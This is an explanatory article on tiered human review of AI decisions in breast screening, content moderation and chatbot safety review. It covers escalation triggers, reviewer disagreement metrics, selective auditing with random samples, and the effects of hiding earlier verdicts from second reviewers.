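# Escalation and dissent in tiered human review of AI decisions

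## What tiered human review is and where reviewers disagree

In tiered human review, people check the output of an AI system and pass some cases to others with more expertise or authority. Screening programmes are testing it with software that reads breast X-rays. Social media companies use it when software picks out posts that may break their rules, and AI companies use it when software flags a chatbot conversation as possibly dangerous. An *AI decision* is a verdict, flag or recommendation from an AI system that people may check before or after it takes effect. A *tier* is a level of review, and *escalation* means moving a case to a higher tier for decision.

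Tiers exist largely because expert attention is scarce. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes a common division of labour at online platforms. Outside vendors handle the large queues that have settled procedures. The company's own specialists investigate high-risk content and escalations, which arrive in the tens or hundreds, compared with thousands of user reports.

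### One decision, step by step

The simplest full version of tiered human review has three tiers: the AI system, ordinary reviewers above it, and an upper tier. For example, a platform's AI system might mark a post as a threat of violence and either remove it immediately or only put it in a queue for review. The *default action* is what happens to a case while it waits for review, or if nobody reviews it in time, and somebody has to choose it before the first case arrives.

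A first reviewer compares the post with the platform's rules and can approve the AI decision or object to it. Suppose she objects because she recognises the words as a song lyric. Her recorded disagreement is a *dissent*. A second reviewer then checks the same post. His is an *independent review* if he cannot see her verdict, which could otherwise influence his. Suppose he agrees with the AI decision. Two reviewers of equal standing now disagree, and in this system that split is the *escalation trigger*, the condition that sends a case to a higher tier.

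The case goes to the *upper tier*, which is whoever receives escalated cases, whether a third reviewer, a panel, specialists or the company's leaders. The upper tier settles the dispute between the earlier reviewers, which is called *arbitration*. It might overrule the second reviewer and the AI and restore the post, or overrule the first reviewer and leave the post down. In that case, she may still think the upper tier was wrong, and what happens to her opinion depends on whether she has been given somewhere to send it.

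Real systems leave steps out. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes extra checks for posts from prominent accounts. Around 2021, a post under these checks generally went to the escalations team only if a regional team had first found a violation. So if a regional reviewer wrongly cleared a post, the case closed and no second person saw the mistake.

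The bottom tier has a similar gap. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* distinguishes false positives, where a platform acts when it should not, from false negatives, where it fails to act when it should. Reviewers who see only what the AI flags can correct its false positives, but they never see the threats it missed. To catch those, they need a separate source of cases, such as user reports or a sample of unflagged material.

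### Where the evidence comes from

Breast screening provides the best measurements. In the programme run by Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two specialists currently read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third expert or a panel arbitrates when they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a public trial registry, describes a randomised trial called EDITH that will compare this practice with two alternatives across roughly 30 centres and 660,000 women. In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, AI reads first and its score determines whether one or two specialists read the mammogram. Recruitment began in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. Screening has an advantage over the other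 settings because researchers can follow the women for years and find out who had cancer.

Platform moderation offers far more cases but a less reliable way to check whether decisions were right. Whether a post broke the rules is a human judgement, so platforms estimate their error rates by having people review a sample of decisions again. They rarely publish the results, as Davy complains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, and outsiders mostly get counts of removals and appeals.

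The review of flagged chatbot conversations is the newest and least measured setting. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, and a small subset gets a deeper investigation that can end with a call to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, expects the company's regular reports to begin in early 2027. Until then, the evidence is mainly company statements and journalism.

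### Three kinds of disagreement

In all of these settings, a person can disagree with the AI, with a colleague on the same tier, or with someone higher up. Organisations need more than one way to handle these disagreements, because no single way works well for all of them.

When a human reviewer disagrees with the AI, the two usually cannot discuss it. The reviewer sees a verdict, perhaps with a score or a box drawn on an image, and has to guess the reasons for it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) suggest that specialists may have overruled some correct AI recalls because they could not see why the AI had made them.

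The AI's mistakes also tend to come in batches. A tired reviewer misreads one lyric, but a system that mistakes lyrics for threats will do so every time the song comes up, across far more cases than one reviewer could handle. An objection to an AI decision is therefore useful beyond the case itself, and somebody should collect the objections in a form that lets engineers spot the pattern. Unlike managers of human staff, engineers can also change how many disagreements reach people by raising or lowering the AI's threshold, the score above which it flags a case.

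When two reviewers on the same tier disagree, neither verdict outranks the other, so the system needs a third opinion or a rule. It helps to know why they disagree before choosing one. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* links inconsistent verdicts to vague or subjective policies, differences in training between teams or locations, and reviewers' varying experience and ability. A third reviewer will probably correct the error if one of the first two overlooked a line of text. But if the policy doesn't specify whether quoted lyrics count as threats, a third reviewer only adds a vote, and the team will split again over the next lyric unless the policy is made clearer.

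About a dozen OpenAI employees disagreed over one flagged account in June 2025, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw a possible real-world threat, while others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police. At least part of the dispute was about what that standard required, and rereading the messages would not have settled that part.

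**A lower tier may disagree with a higher one.** OpenAI's leaders ended that argument by deciding not to report the user. The same kind of conflict can span many cases. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* recounts, from the same newspaper's reporting, that investigators at the company wanted far more police referrals than its legal staff did. The higher tier's authority settles such disputes, whether or not it is right. Escalating the case will not help, because the higher tier already has it. That tier may know things the reviewer doesn't, such as the law or how similar cases turned out. It may also have read only a half-page summary of a conversation that the reviewer read line by line. This kind of disagreement therefore needs a record that outlasts the decision and a route to someone who can reopen it.

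Grading reviewers against the upper tier's verdicts counts every disagreement as the reviewer's mistake by definition, and leaves the upper tier's own mistakes out of the figures. Many organisations will be tempted to do this because those verdicts are the most expert available. Only a fact from outside the system, such as a cancer that turns up two years later, can show that the junior reviewer was right.

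### The basic measures, with an invented example

Four measures recur in the evidence, and the following example illustrates them with invented figures. An AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer checks all 1,000 and objects to 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

| Invented figures | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decision is wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
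| AI decision is right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with a real problem that a reviewer or system catches. Here, she catches 40 of 50 wrong AI decisions, so her sensitivity is 80%. (Davy calls this recall, the data scientist's term.) *Specificity* is the share of cases without a problem that a reviewer or system correctly passes. She passes 855 of 950 correct decisions, so her specificity is 90%.

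About 70% of her objections (95 of 135) are mistaken, even though both figures look respectable. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more mistaken objections than sound ones. The effect gets stronger as the AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 8 of them and object mistakenly 99 times, so about one objection in 13 would be sound.

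Now suppose that each of her objections reversed the AI decision. She would fix 40 errors, but the 10 she missed would stand, and she would turn 95 right decisions into wrong ones. That makes 105 errors, compared with 50 if there were no reviewer. She would do more good than harm only if leaving an AI error in place does more than about 2.4 times as much damage as reversing a right decision. A missed cancer plausibly does that much more damage than an unnecessary follow-up appointment, but a missed spam post may well not do that much more damage than a wrongly deleted post.

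The other option is to have someone check the objections before they take effect. An upper tier that never erred would accept 40 of the 135 objections and dismiss the other 95, or about 70%. The only remaining errors would be the 10 that the reviewer missed. A high dismissal rate alone is therefore poor evidence that senior staff are ignoring their juniors.

Real reviewers can have much higher specificity than this invented one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. AI-supported reading had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for the standard two readers without AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages measure how well readers find cancers, not an AI's errors, so they cannot directly replace the invented ones. But at a specificity of 98.5%,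 the invented reviewer would make about 14 mistaken objections instead of 95, and the upper tier would receive about 54 cases, most of them genuine errors.

*Agreement* is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. If we count the AI as the second reviewer, it and the human agree on 865 of 1,000 cases (86.5%), including the 10 errors that both accept. A reviewer who approved every case without reading it would reach 100% agreement. She would also be right more often than the careful reviewer, in 95% of cases against 89.5%, while catching no errors. When errors are rare, neither agreement nor the percentage of correct verdicts is enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves everything unread.

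The *overturn rate* is the share of re-reviewed decisions that the later review reverses. If the infallible upper tier re-reviews the 135 disputed AI decisions and reverses 40, the rate is about 30%. As a share of all 1,000 decisions, the same 40 reversals give a rate of 4%. Both versions are in use. TSPA defines the rate as successful appeals divided by either all content decisions or enforcement actions, and it warns that platforms use the same names for different measures. Comparing two overturn rates therefore requires knowing what each one divides by.

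Even with the denominator settled, the rate is hard to interpret. TSPA points out that a high rate can mean that the first decisions were poor or that the appeals process works well, while a low one can mean that the decisions were sound or that users have given up appealing. Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta had wrongly acted against at least some additional posts. It is impossible to tell how many from the appeals, because many people whose posts are removed by mistake never appeal.

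## Choosing which AI decisions get more than one reviewer

The simplest policy is to give every case two reviewers, as breast screening programmes do in Britain, Germany and many other countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the workload this involves. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and the programmes are short of radiologists. Organisations that can't give every case two reviewers have to choose which AI decisions a person checks at all, and which of those a second person also checks. They can use largely the same methods for both choices.

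The Swedish screening trial described earlier, MASAI, tested one such method. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans that scored 10 went to two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that reading work fell by 44.2%, and radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI group did no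 worse. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it is unclear how much of the result came from using the scores to decide how many radiologists read each scan.

MASAI's rule would also have assigned a single reader to more than half of the interval cancers, those that surfaced after screening, in a set of Norwegian scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* analyzed these past scans and found that the AI version from MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers.

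### Predicting where moderators will split

Content moderators usually decide alone, so most of their disagreements go unnoticed. Two studies of large Reddit communities, from 2019 and 2023, had moderators review the same comments. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in the earlier study and 13% of 134 in the later one. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) started from these figures in *Venire*. Five of the eight moderators they interviewed thought disagreements were rare in their own teams, though one added that moderators seldom know what their colleagues decided.

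Panels for every comment would reveal the splits, but would at least double the work. Venire was a research prototype that tried to find the likely splits in advance:

1. The researchers trained a language model on past moderation decisions. Each example paired a comment with the moderator who had handled it, and the model learned to predict that moderator's verdict. It could not learn about disagreement directly, because moderation logs mostly contain one verdict per comment.
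2. For each new comment, the model predicted how every moderator on the team would vote. Venire then calculated what share would remove the comment, and how likely two randomly chosen moderators were to disagree.
3. A moderator opened the case and either decided it alone or started a panel. Venire recommended a panel if it predicted that neither side would reach 70% of the team. It also prompted a moderator who had declined to start one if it predicted that at least 80% of the team would decide the other way.
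4. A panel case stayed in the queue until a set number of moderators had voted, and the majority decided. Moderators could not see how others had voted until they had voted themselves.

Koshy and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many panels a team would need. They took 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with toxicity ratings from five people, and tested their method on a held-out part. One randomly drawn rating served as the first decision. To simulate a panel, they drew a second rating, and then a third if the first two differed. They measured consistency by how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them.

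On a smaller and more realistic dataset, in which 34 paid participants applied a Reddit community's rule against rudeness, it took about 60%. The model learned from only 3,280 comments with one verdict each, much as in a real log. Its predictions of whether raters would split were 62% accurate, about the same as the participants' own guesses. Koshy and colleagues did not determine which difference between the datasets caused the drop. A team training on its own logs should probably plan for closer to 60% than 30%.

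Both percentages come from a rule that compared the first moderator's verdict with the model's predicted majority verdict and escalated the cases where the two differed most. Ranking cases by the predicted split alone did not seem to improve consistency, because extra votes help little when moderators are closely divided. Suppose 60% of moderators would remove a comment. One moderator sides with that majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three does so about 65% of the time. Now suppose 90% would remove a comment, but the first moderator kept it. A panel would reverse that decision 81% of the time, even though the comment is hardly contested.

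Predicted splits are still useful for finding unclear rules. They were better than random selection at revealing disagreements, and several of the moderators expected such cases to prompt policy changes. But a team that wants better verdicts from its panels needs to know more than where people differ. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports the same problem in choosing which aspects of a case a person should score after an AI has scored them all. Choosing the aspects with the most predicted disagreement did consistently worse than also weighing how much each aspect helped predict the outcome.

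Venire's model was small by today's standards, but a newer one may not predict splits much better. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models of early 2025 on hate speech, emotions in posts and preferences between chatbot answers. On the items that divided people most, models trained to reason towards checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of outputs, the reasoning models mostly treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large ones on most of the test sets. Current models may do better, but a team should check them against its own past disagreements before relying on them.

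### Low confidence and human disagreement

A cheaper approach is to escalate the decisions the AI is least sure about. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (October 2026) tested whether this finds the cases that people disagree about. The test used 142,658 public comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. A cheap commercial model estimated the probability that each comment was toxic, and Yadav treated estimates closer to 50% as less confident.

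Yadav then tested how well low confidence identified contested comments, defined as the quarter with the most human disagreement. The AUROC was 0.46, meaning that a randomly chosen contested comment had a 46% chance of ranking as less confident than a randomly chosen uncontested one, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The model often gave its highest confidence scores to sarcastic and coded comments that divided the raters. A platform that sent people only this model's low-confidence decisions could therefore automate many contested cases without noticing.

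Narrower questions worked better. The model also judged whether each comment was an insult, a threat, an identity attack and so on, and the average uncertainty of six such answers scored 0.75. This improvement may not carry over to other systems. On a set of 435 comments that Yadav used to compare several models, the two approaches scored closer together, at 0.56 and 0.61. Specialised toxicity classifiers did better with their ordinary confidence, although some had trained on the same collection of comments. On a separate hate-speech dataset, the six-question method scored only 0.52.

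Confidence did better when the goal was to avoid serious mistakes. Yadav assumed a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for a human review. If half the raters call a comment toxic, removing it automatically has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating the most contested comments has no advantage. Under these assumptions, the comments most worth escalating are those that about one in six raters call toxic, because either leaving one up or removing it automatically has an expected penalty of about 0.83.

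On an overall cost score, where lower is better, escalating at random scored 0.546, the six-question method 0.542 and low confidence 0.504. The best possible choice would have scored 0.417. Low confidence did well partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it put the probability at 50%, only 24% of people called the comment toxic, which happened to be fairly close to one in six. Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities and then ranking cases by the expected cost of the automatic action. Otherwise, low confidence could point a team with different costs to the wrong cases.

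### Sorting disagreements among AI agents

In *Knowing When to Escalate* (October 2026), Wawer and Chudziak looked for contested cases by comparing the reasoning of five AI agents. The agents were copies of one language model, each given a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or following the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. Software then measured how similar the five explanations were.

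This produced four patterns. The verdicts counted as the same if at least four of the five agents agreed. The table gives results for 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset, with human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' verdicts | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
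| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in cases where agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts. The agents notice much the same things about a post but weigh them differently, which may mean that the decision depends on values. Wawer and Chudziak propose sending such cases to people. The four-pattern method scored an AUROC of 0.72 at finding the quarter of items with the most human disagreement, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone and 0.68 for differences in reasoning alone. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

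The gain is modest and seems to come mostly from comparing the agents' verdicts. An earlier workshop version with 600 items, Wawer and Chudziak's *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, found no statistically significant difference between the two patterns with different verdicts. That version sent both patterns to people. Doing the same with the 1,000 items above would escalate 762 of them. Ordinary traffic probably contains more clear-cut posts than this sample, but a team would need to measure its own escalation rate before adopting the method. People also disagreed more about the 41 items on which the agents agreed in both reasoning and verdict than about those on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons, so the closest agreement among agents did not mark the safest cases to automate.

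Wawer and Chudziak used items from the same hate-speech dataset on which Yadav's six questions had failed. Giving agents competing priorities may therefore capture something that narrower questions miss, although the two papers sampled the data and measured disagreement differently. Both papers compared AI output with existing human ratings and did not test live reviewers, so it remains unknown whether moderators would make better decisions if they received the cases these methods select.

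### High stakes, actual disagreement and a reviewer's own request

An organisation can also skip prediction and require a second reviewer whenever a mistake would be serious. An AI company might do this for every proposed referral to the police. But the rule would also need to cover serious cases in which the first reviewer decides against a referral, or the second reviewer would never see a threat that the first one missed.

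When there are too many serious cases to give each one more than one reviewer, the organisation needs to rank them. Meta's cross-check ranker, for example, uses a post's likely reach as well as the chance of a mistake. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to act on the error, and that the cost of the review also matters. On a test with enough capacity to review 20% of a language model's answers, ranking by all these factors reduced exposure to wrong answers about as much as ranking by risk alone. It scored better on a measure that accounted for which errors a reviewer could act on, but that advantage depends on the test's assumptions about which types of error those are.

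If a person already checks every AI decision, the organisation can bring in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, with the first person and the AI deciding independently. They reanalysed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The method used 28–44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three people, and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. It works best when the AI is about as accurate as the people and the *error correlation* is low, meaning that they tend not to make mistakes on the same cases. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the second person doesn't see the case.

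Reviewers can also ask for help themselves. Six moderators tried Venire on real comments in a test queue, and all six started panels when they were unsure. One also did so to keep personal disagreement with a commenter from affecting the decision, a reason no model would have detected. But a reviewer who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Two moderators in the earlier interviews doubted that their colleagues would be self-aware enough to question their own decisions.

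Model predictions can help moderators choose which cases to send to a panel, since five of the six moderators considered a panel when the prediction differed from their own verdict. But predictions can also discourage panel requests. One moderator said that if they were unsure about a case and the model's prediction seemed certain, they would probably follow it and not start a panel.

### Why a random share belongs beside any targeted one

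The options suit different purposes, and an organisation can combine them.

| Who gets another reviewer | What speaks for it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | No selection rule can go wrong | Errors that both reviewers make |
| High-stakes cases | Easy to explain and enforce | Many small errors that add up |
| Low-confidence AI decisions | Cheap, and can reduce costly errors | Confident mistakes and contested cases |
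| Predicted human disagreement | Finds unclear rules and contested values | Errors that most people would spot |
| Actual disagreement with the AI | Needs no prediction | Errors that the person and the AI share |
| A reviewer's request | Uses doubts that only the reviewer has | Errors by confident reviewers |
| A random share | Every case has a chance of selection | Most individual errors |

Choosing decisions at random for extra review is an inefficient way to find errors, but among the rules here that select only some decisions, it is the only one that shows how many errors the others miss. Reviewers never see the threats the AI missed if they get only flagged posts, or its confident mistakes if they get only low-confidence decisions.

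Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build a random share into the method itself. An expert reviews every AI decision below a confidence threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest. The organisation chooses α, the share of AI errors that it will allow to go unreviewed. Whenever the expert finds an error, the threshold moves:

- If the error was below the threshold, the threshold falls by η × α, where η sets the size of the steps.
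- If the error was in the random share, the threshold rises by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ.

With α at 10% and γ at 5%, an error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.1η, while an error found in the random share raises it by 17η. The rise is so large because each error in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the full set. Without the random share, the expert would find only errors below the threshold. Each would lower the threshold, so the system would review fewer and fewer decisions and leave high-confidence errors uncounted.

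Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where n is the expected number of AI errors. When n is 1,000, a 5% random share contributes 2 percentage points to this limit and a 1% share contributes 10. A small random share therefore saves work but takes longer to give reliable results, and the guarantee is weak if errors are rare. The proof assumes that the expert is always right, so a real system would miss more errors than the formula implies.

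Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes targeted and random cases when staff review requests for advance benefit payments. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model refers requests with a high risk of fraud to staff, along with a random control group. In 2024/25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. Without the control group, the department would have known how often staff declined flagged requests, but would have had no rate for random requests to compare it with. Staff don't see a risk rating and aren't told that the model made the referral, so they have no obvious reason to read the random cases less carefully.

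## Deciding what the second reviewer may see

The DWP's decision to hide the risk rating from its staff is one example of a choice that every organisation with second reviewers has to make. It can show the second reviewer:

- only the case, as if nobody had looked at it before
- the first reviewer's verdict
- the verdict and the reasons for it, such as marks on an image or a note about the rule a post broke
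- all of this, plus whether the first verdict came from a person or an AI

Timing matters too. A second reviewer can get this information at the start, or only after recording a verdict of his own.

The main argument for hiding the first verdict is *anchoring*, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first information they receive. A moderator who opens a post already labelled as a threat will probably look for the threat. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, for example by accepting a wrong verdict or not looking further when the system has found nothing. Either bias makes the second review less useful than an independent check.

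### Agreement can rise while more errors get through

The reviewer in the first section's invented example objected to 80% of the 50 wrong AI decisions and 10% of the 950 right ones. Suppose a second reviewer with the same abilities also checks all 1,000. How much he adds depends on the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same cases.

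Two formulas give the results:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

P(disagree) = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Here m, the chance that one reviewer misses a wrong AI decision, is 0.2. The chance that a reviewer objects, p, is 0.8 for wrong AI decisions and 0.1 for right ones, so we apply the second formula to each group separately. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on 16 of the 50 wrong decisions and 171 of the 950 right ones.

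| Invented figures | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which the reviewers disagree | 187 | about 94 |
| Agreement | 81% | 91% |
| Wrong AI decisions that both miss | 2 | 6 |
| Right AI decisions that both object to | about 10 | about 52 |
| Cohen's kappa (explained below) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The team with correlated errors misses three times as many errors as the other team. But its reviewers agree more often and send the upper tier half as many cases, so a manager who tracked only agreement and the number of disputes would think it was the better team.

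The mistaken objections are a bigger problem. Suppose two matching objections reverse an AI decision without further review, and an infallible upper tier settles every disagreement. About 12 errors remain if the reviewers' errors are unrelated and about 58 if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 50 if there were no reviewers.

*Cohen's kappa* is a common attempt to improve on raw agreement. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

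κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each invented reviewer objects to 13.5% of cases. Two people who objected at random at that rate would agree about 77% of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance, so 81% agreement is a kappa of only 0.20. The correction helps spot a reviewer who approves everything unread. He would agree with the careful reviewer on 86.5% of cases, but their kappa would be 0.

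However, kappa can't distinguish two reviewers who are both right from two who are both wrong. In the table, kappa triples when the number of missed errors triples. It also depends on the mix of cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 AI decisions were wrong, the same two reviewers with unrelated errors would have a kappa of 0.05, although neither had become worse at the job. Berger and colleagues note in their work on the hybrid confirmation tree that a high kappa is possible only when the two parties are about equally accurate. A low kappa may just mean that one party is much more accurate than the other.

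Real figures are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) calculated kappa for 81 pairs of mammogram readers in north-east Scotland. It averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly more or fewer cancers. But the analysis left out interval cancers, which would have included many of the cancers that both readers missed.

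Two reviewers who never see each other's work can still make the same errors, perhaps because they had the same training or because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Choosing a different kind of reviewer may help, since people's decisions tend to be more correlated with other people's than with a machine's, according to research that Berger and colleagues cite. Hiding the first verdict removes only the correlation that comes from one reviewer influencing the other. The best evidence on the size of that part comes from breast screening.

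### What happened when screening programmes hid the first verdict

In English breast screening, the software can either show the second reader the first reader's decision or replace it with the word "Entered". In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared the two practices among 1.1 million women screened between 2012 and 2014. The second reader was blinded, meaning unable to see the first reader's decision, for about a third of the women.

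Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a first reader's decision to recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% of the time when they were blinded to it. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they were blinded. One possible explanation is that readers pass about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from another "no recall", whereas a recall suggests that there is something in the image to find.

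Every disagreement in this comparison went to arbitration. When a second reader copied a mistaken recall, there was no disagreement, so the arbitrators could not reject it. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not, with no clear difference in cancers found. Britain screens more than two million women a year, so two fewer recalls per 1,000 women would mean about 4,000 fewer recalls a year.

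Blinding probably doesn't explain the whole difference. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, 5.09% against 5.35%, although they had no earlier verdict to copy in either case. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients. At the six centres that used both methods, the odds of recall were still 12% lower with blinding. That makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but nobody had randomly assigned readers to a method.

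A Dutch programme came closer to an experiment by alternating between blinded and unblinded reading every month. Its readers read 44,491 screens blinded and 42,996 unblinded. Unlike the English centres, the programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The Dutch researchers later had a third reader judge the disputed cases to estimate what arbitration would have done. The table's figures for all three comparisons are those reported by Cooper and colleagues.

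| Programme | What followed a disagreement | Recalled: blinded / unblinded | Sensitivity: blinded / unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Arbitration | 3.96% / 4.16% | 82.4% / 82.6% |
| Netherlands | Automatic recall | 3.3% / 2.9% | 83.1% / 75.5% |
| Netherlands, retrospective | Simulated arbitration | 2.2% / 2.3% | 76% / 72.7% |

Blinding reduced recalls in England and increased them in the Netherlands. The two results are compatible because the direct effect of blinding is more disagreement between readers, which the two programmes settled differently. In the Dutch programme, each extra disagreement brought a woman back for tests, which caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, followed up the recalled women and found higher biopsy rates under blinded reading. Among women who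 turned out not to have cancer, ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens. In England, arbitrators could dismiss the weaker recalls. An organisation therefore can't predict the effect of blinding until it knows how it will settle the extra disagreements.

In the Scottish service that de Vries and colleagues studied, the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. The two readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced, and less often when the second was. Junior readers were apparently looking and deferring to their seniors, but the researchers could not check this directly because the records didn't show who had looked. A service that offers this option should log each use, and it could reveal the opinion without the name.

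### When both reviewers see the AI's verdict

Two reviewers who work separately can still anchor on the same AI verdict if both start from it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested such an arrangement in Sweden. Radiologists double-read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system's scores and marks on the screen. The second reader never saw the first reader's verdict.

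When they could see the AI's output, both readers dropped many of their earlier suspicions. The first reader changed from positive to negative on 66 women and the second on 102, while only two and four changes went the other way. Most of the dropped suspicions were false alarms, but 25 of the first reader's and 32 of the second's were cancers. After the readers discussed the cases that either had flagged, sensitivity was 75%, down from 81% without AI, and specificity was 86%, up from 67%. Both figures moved closer to the AI's own sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 96%.

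The batch had an unrealistically high number of cancers, and the session with AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. Still, hiding the readers' verdicts from each other didn't keep them from being swayed in the same direction. If an organisation wants two independent human checks on an AI decision, at least one of the reviewers should record a verdict before seeing the AI's. This is easy with mammograms but harder in moderation, where a post's presence in the queue may reveal that the AI flagged it, unless the queue also contains random posts.

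In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines, to test whether people make better decisions with or without the AI's verdict. In one arrangement, a person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. In the other, the hybrid confirmation tree from the previous section, neither the first person nor the tiebreaker saw the advice. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

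The advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice accepted it only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the tiebreaker tended to repeat the AI's mistake.

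This matters a lot if the reviewers are meant to catch the AI's mistakes. The independent method was 10.4 points more accurate than showing advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On those figures, its advantage would disappear if letting an AI error through did about three times as much damage as wrongly rejecting a correct AI verdict. The ratio may well be higher in cancer screening or threat review.

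The comparison also favoured the independent method in one respect, because that method used a second person in 22–49% of cases, while the advice method used only one person. The researchers simulated the tiebreaks by combining judgements that people had made alone. Real tiebreakers would know they were settling a dispute, which might make them more careful.

Explaining the AI's verdict made little difference. The independent method was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. Among dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the advice alone. Independent review has little value if the reviewers can't do the task. The independent method did worse in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

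### More opinions on the screen

A second reviewer may see several verdicts at once, such as the AI's and the first reviewer's. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied a similar situation with 348 online participants in Japan, who made predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

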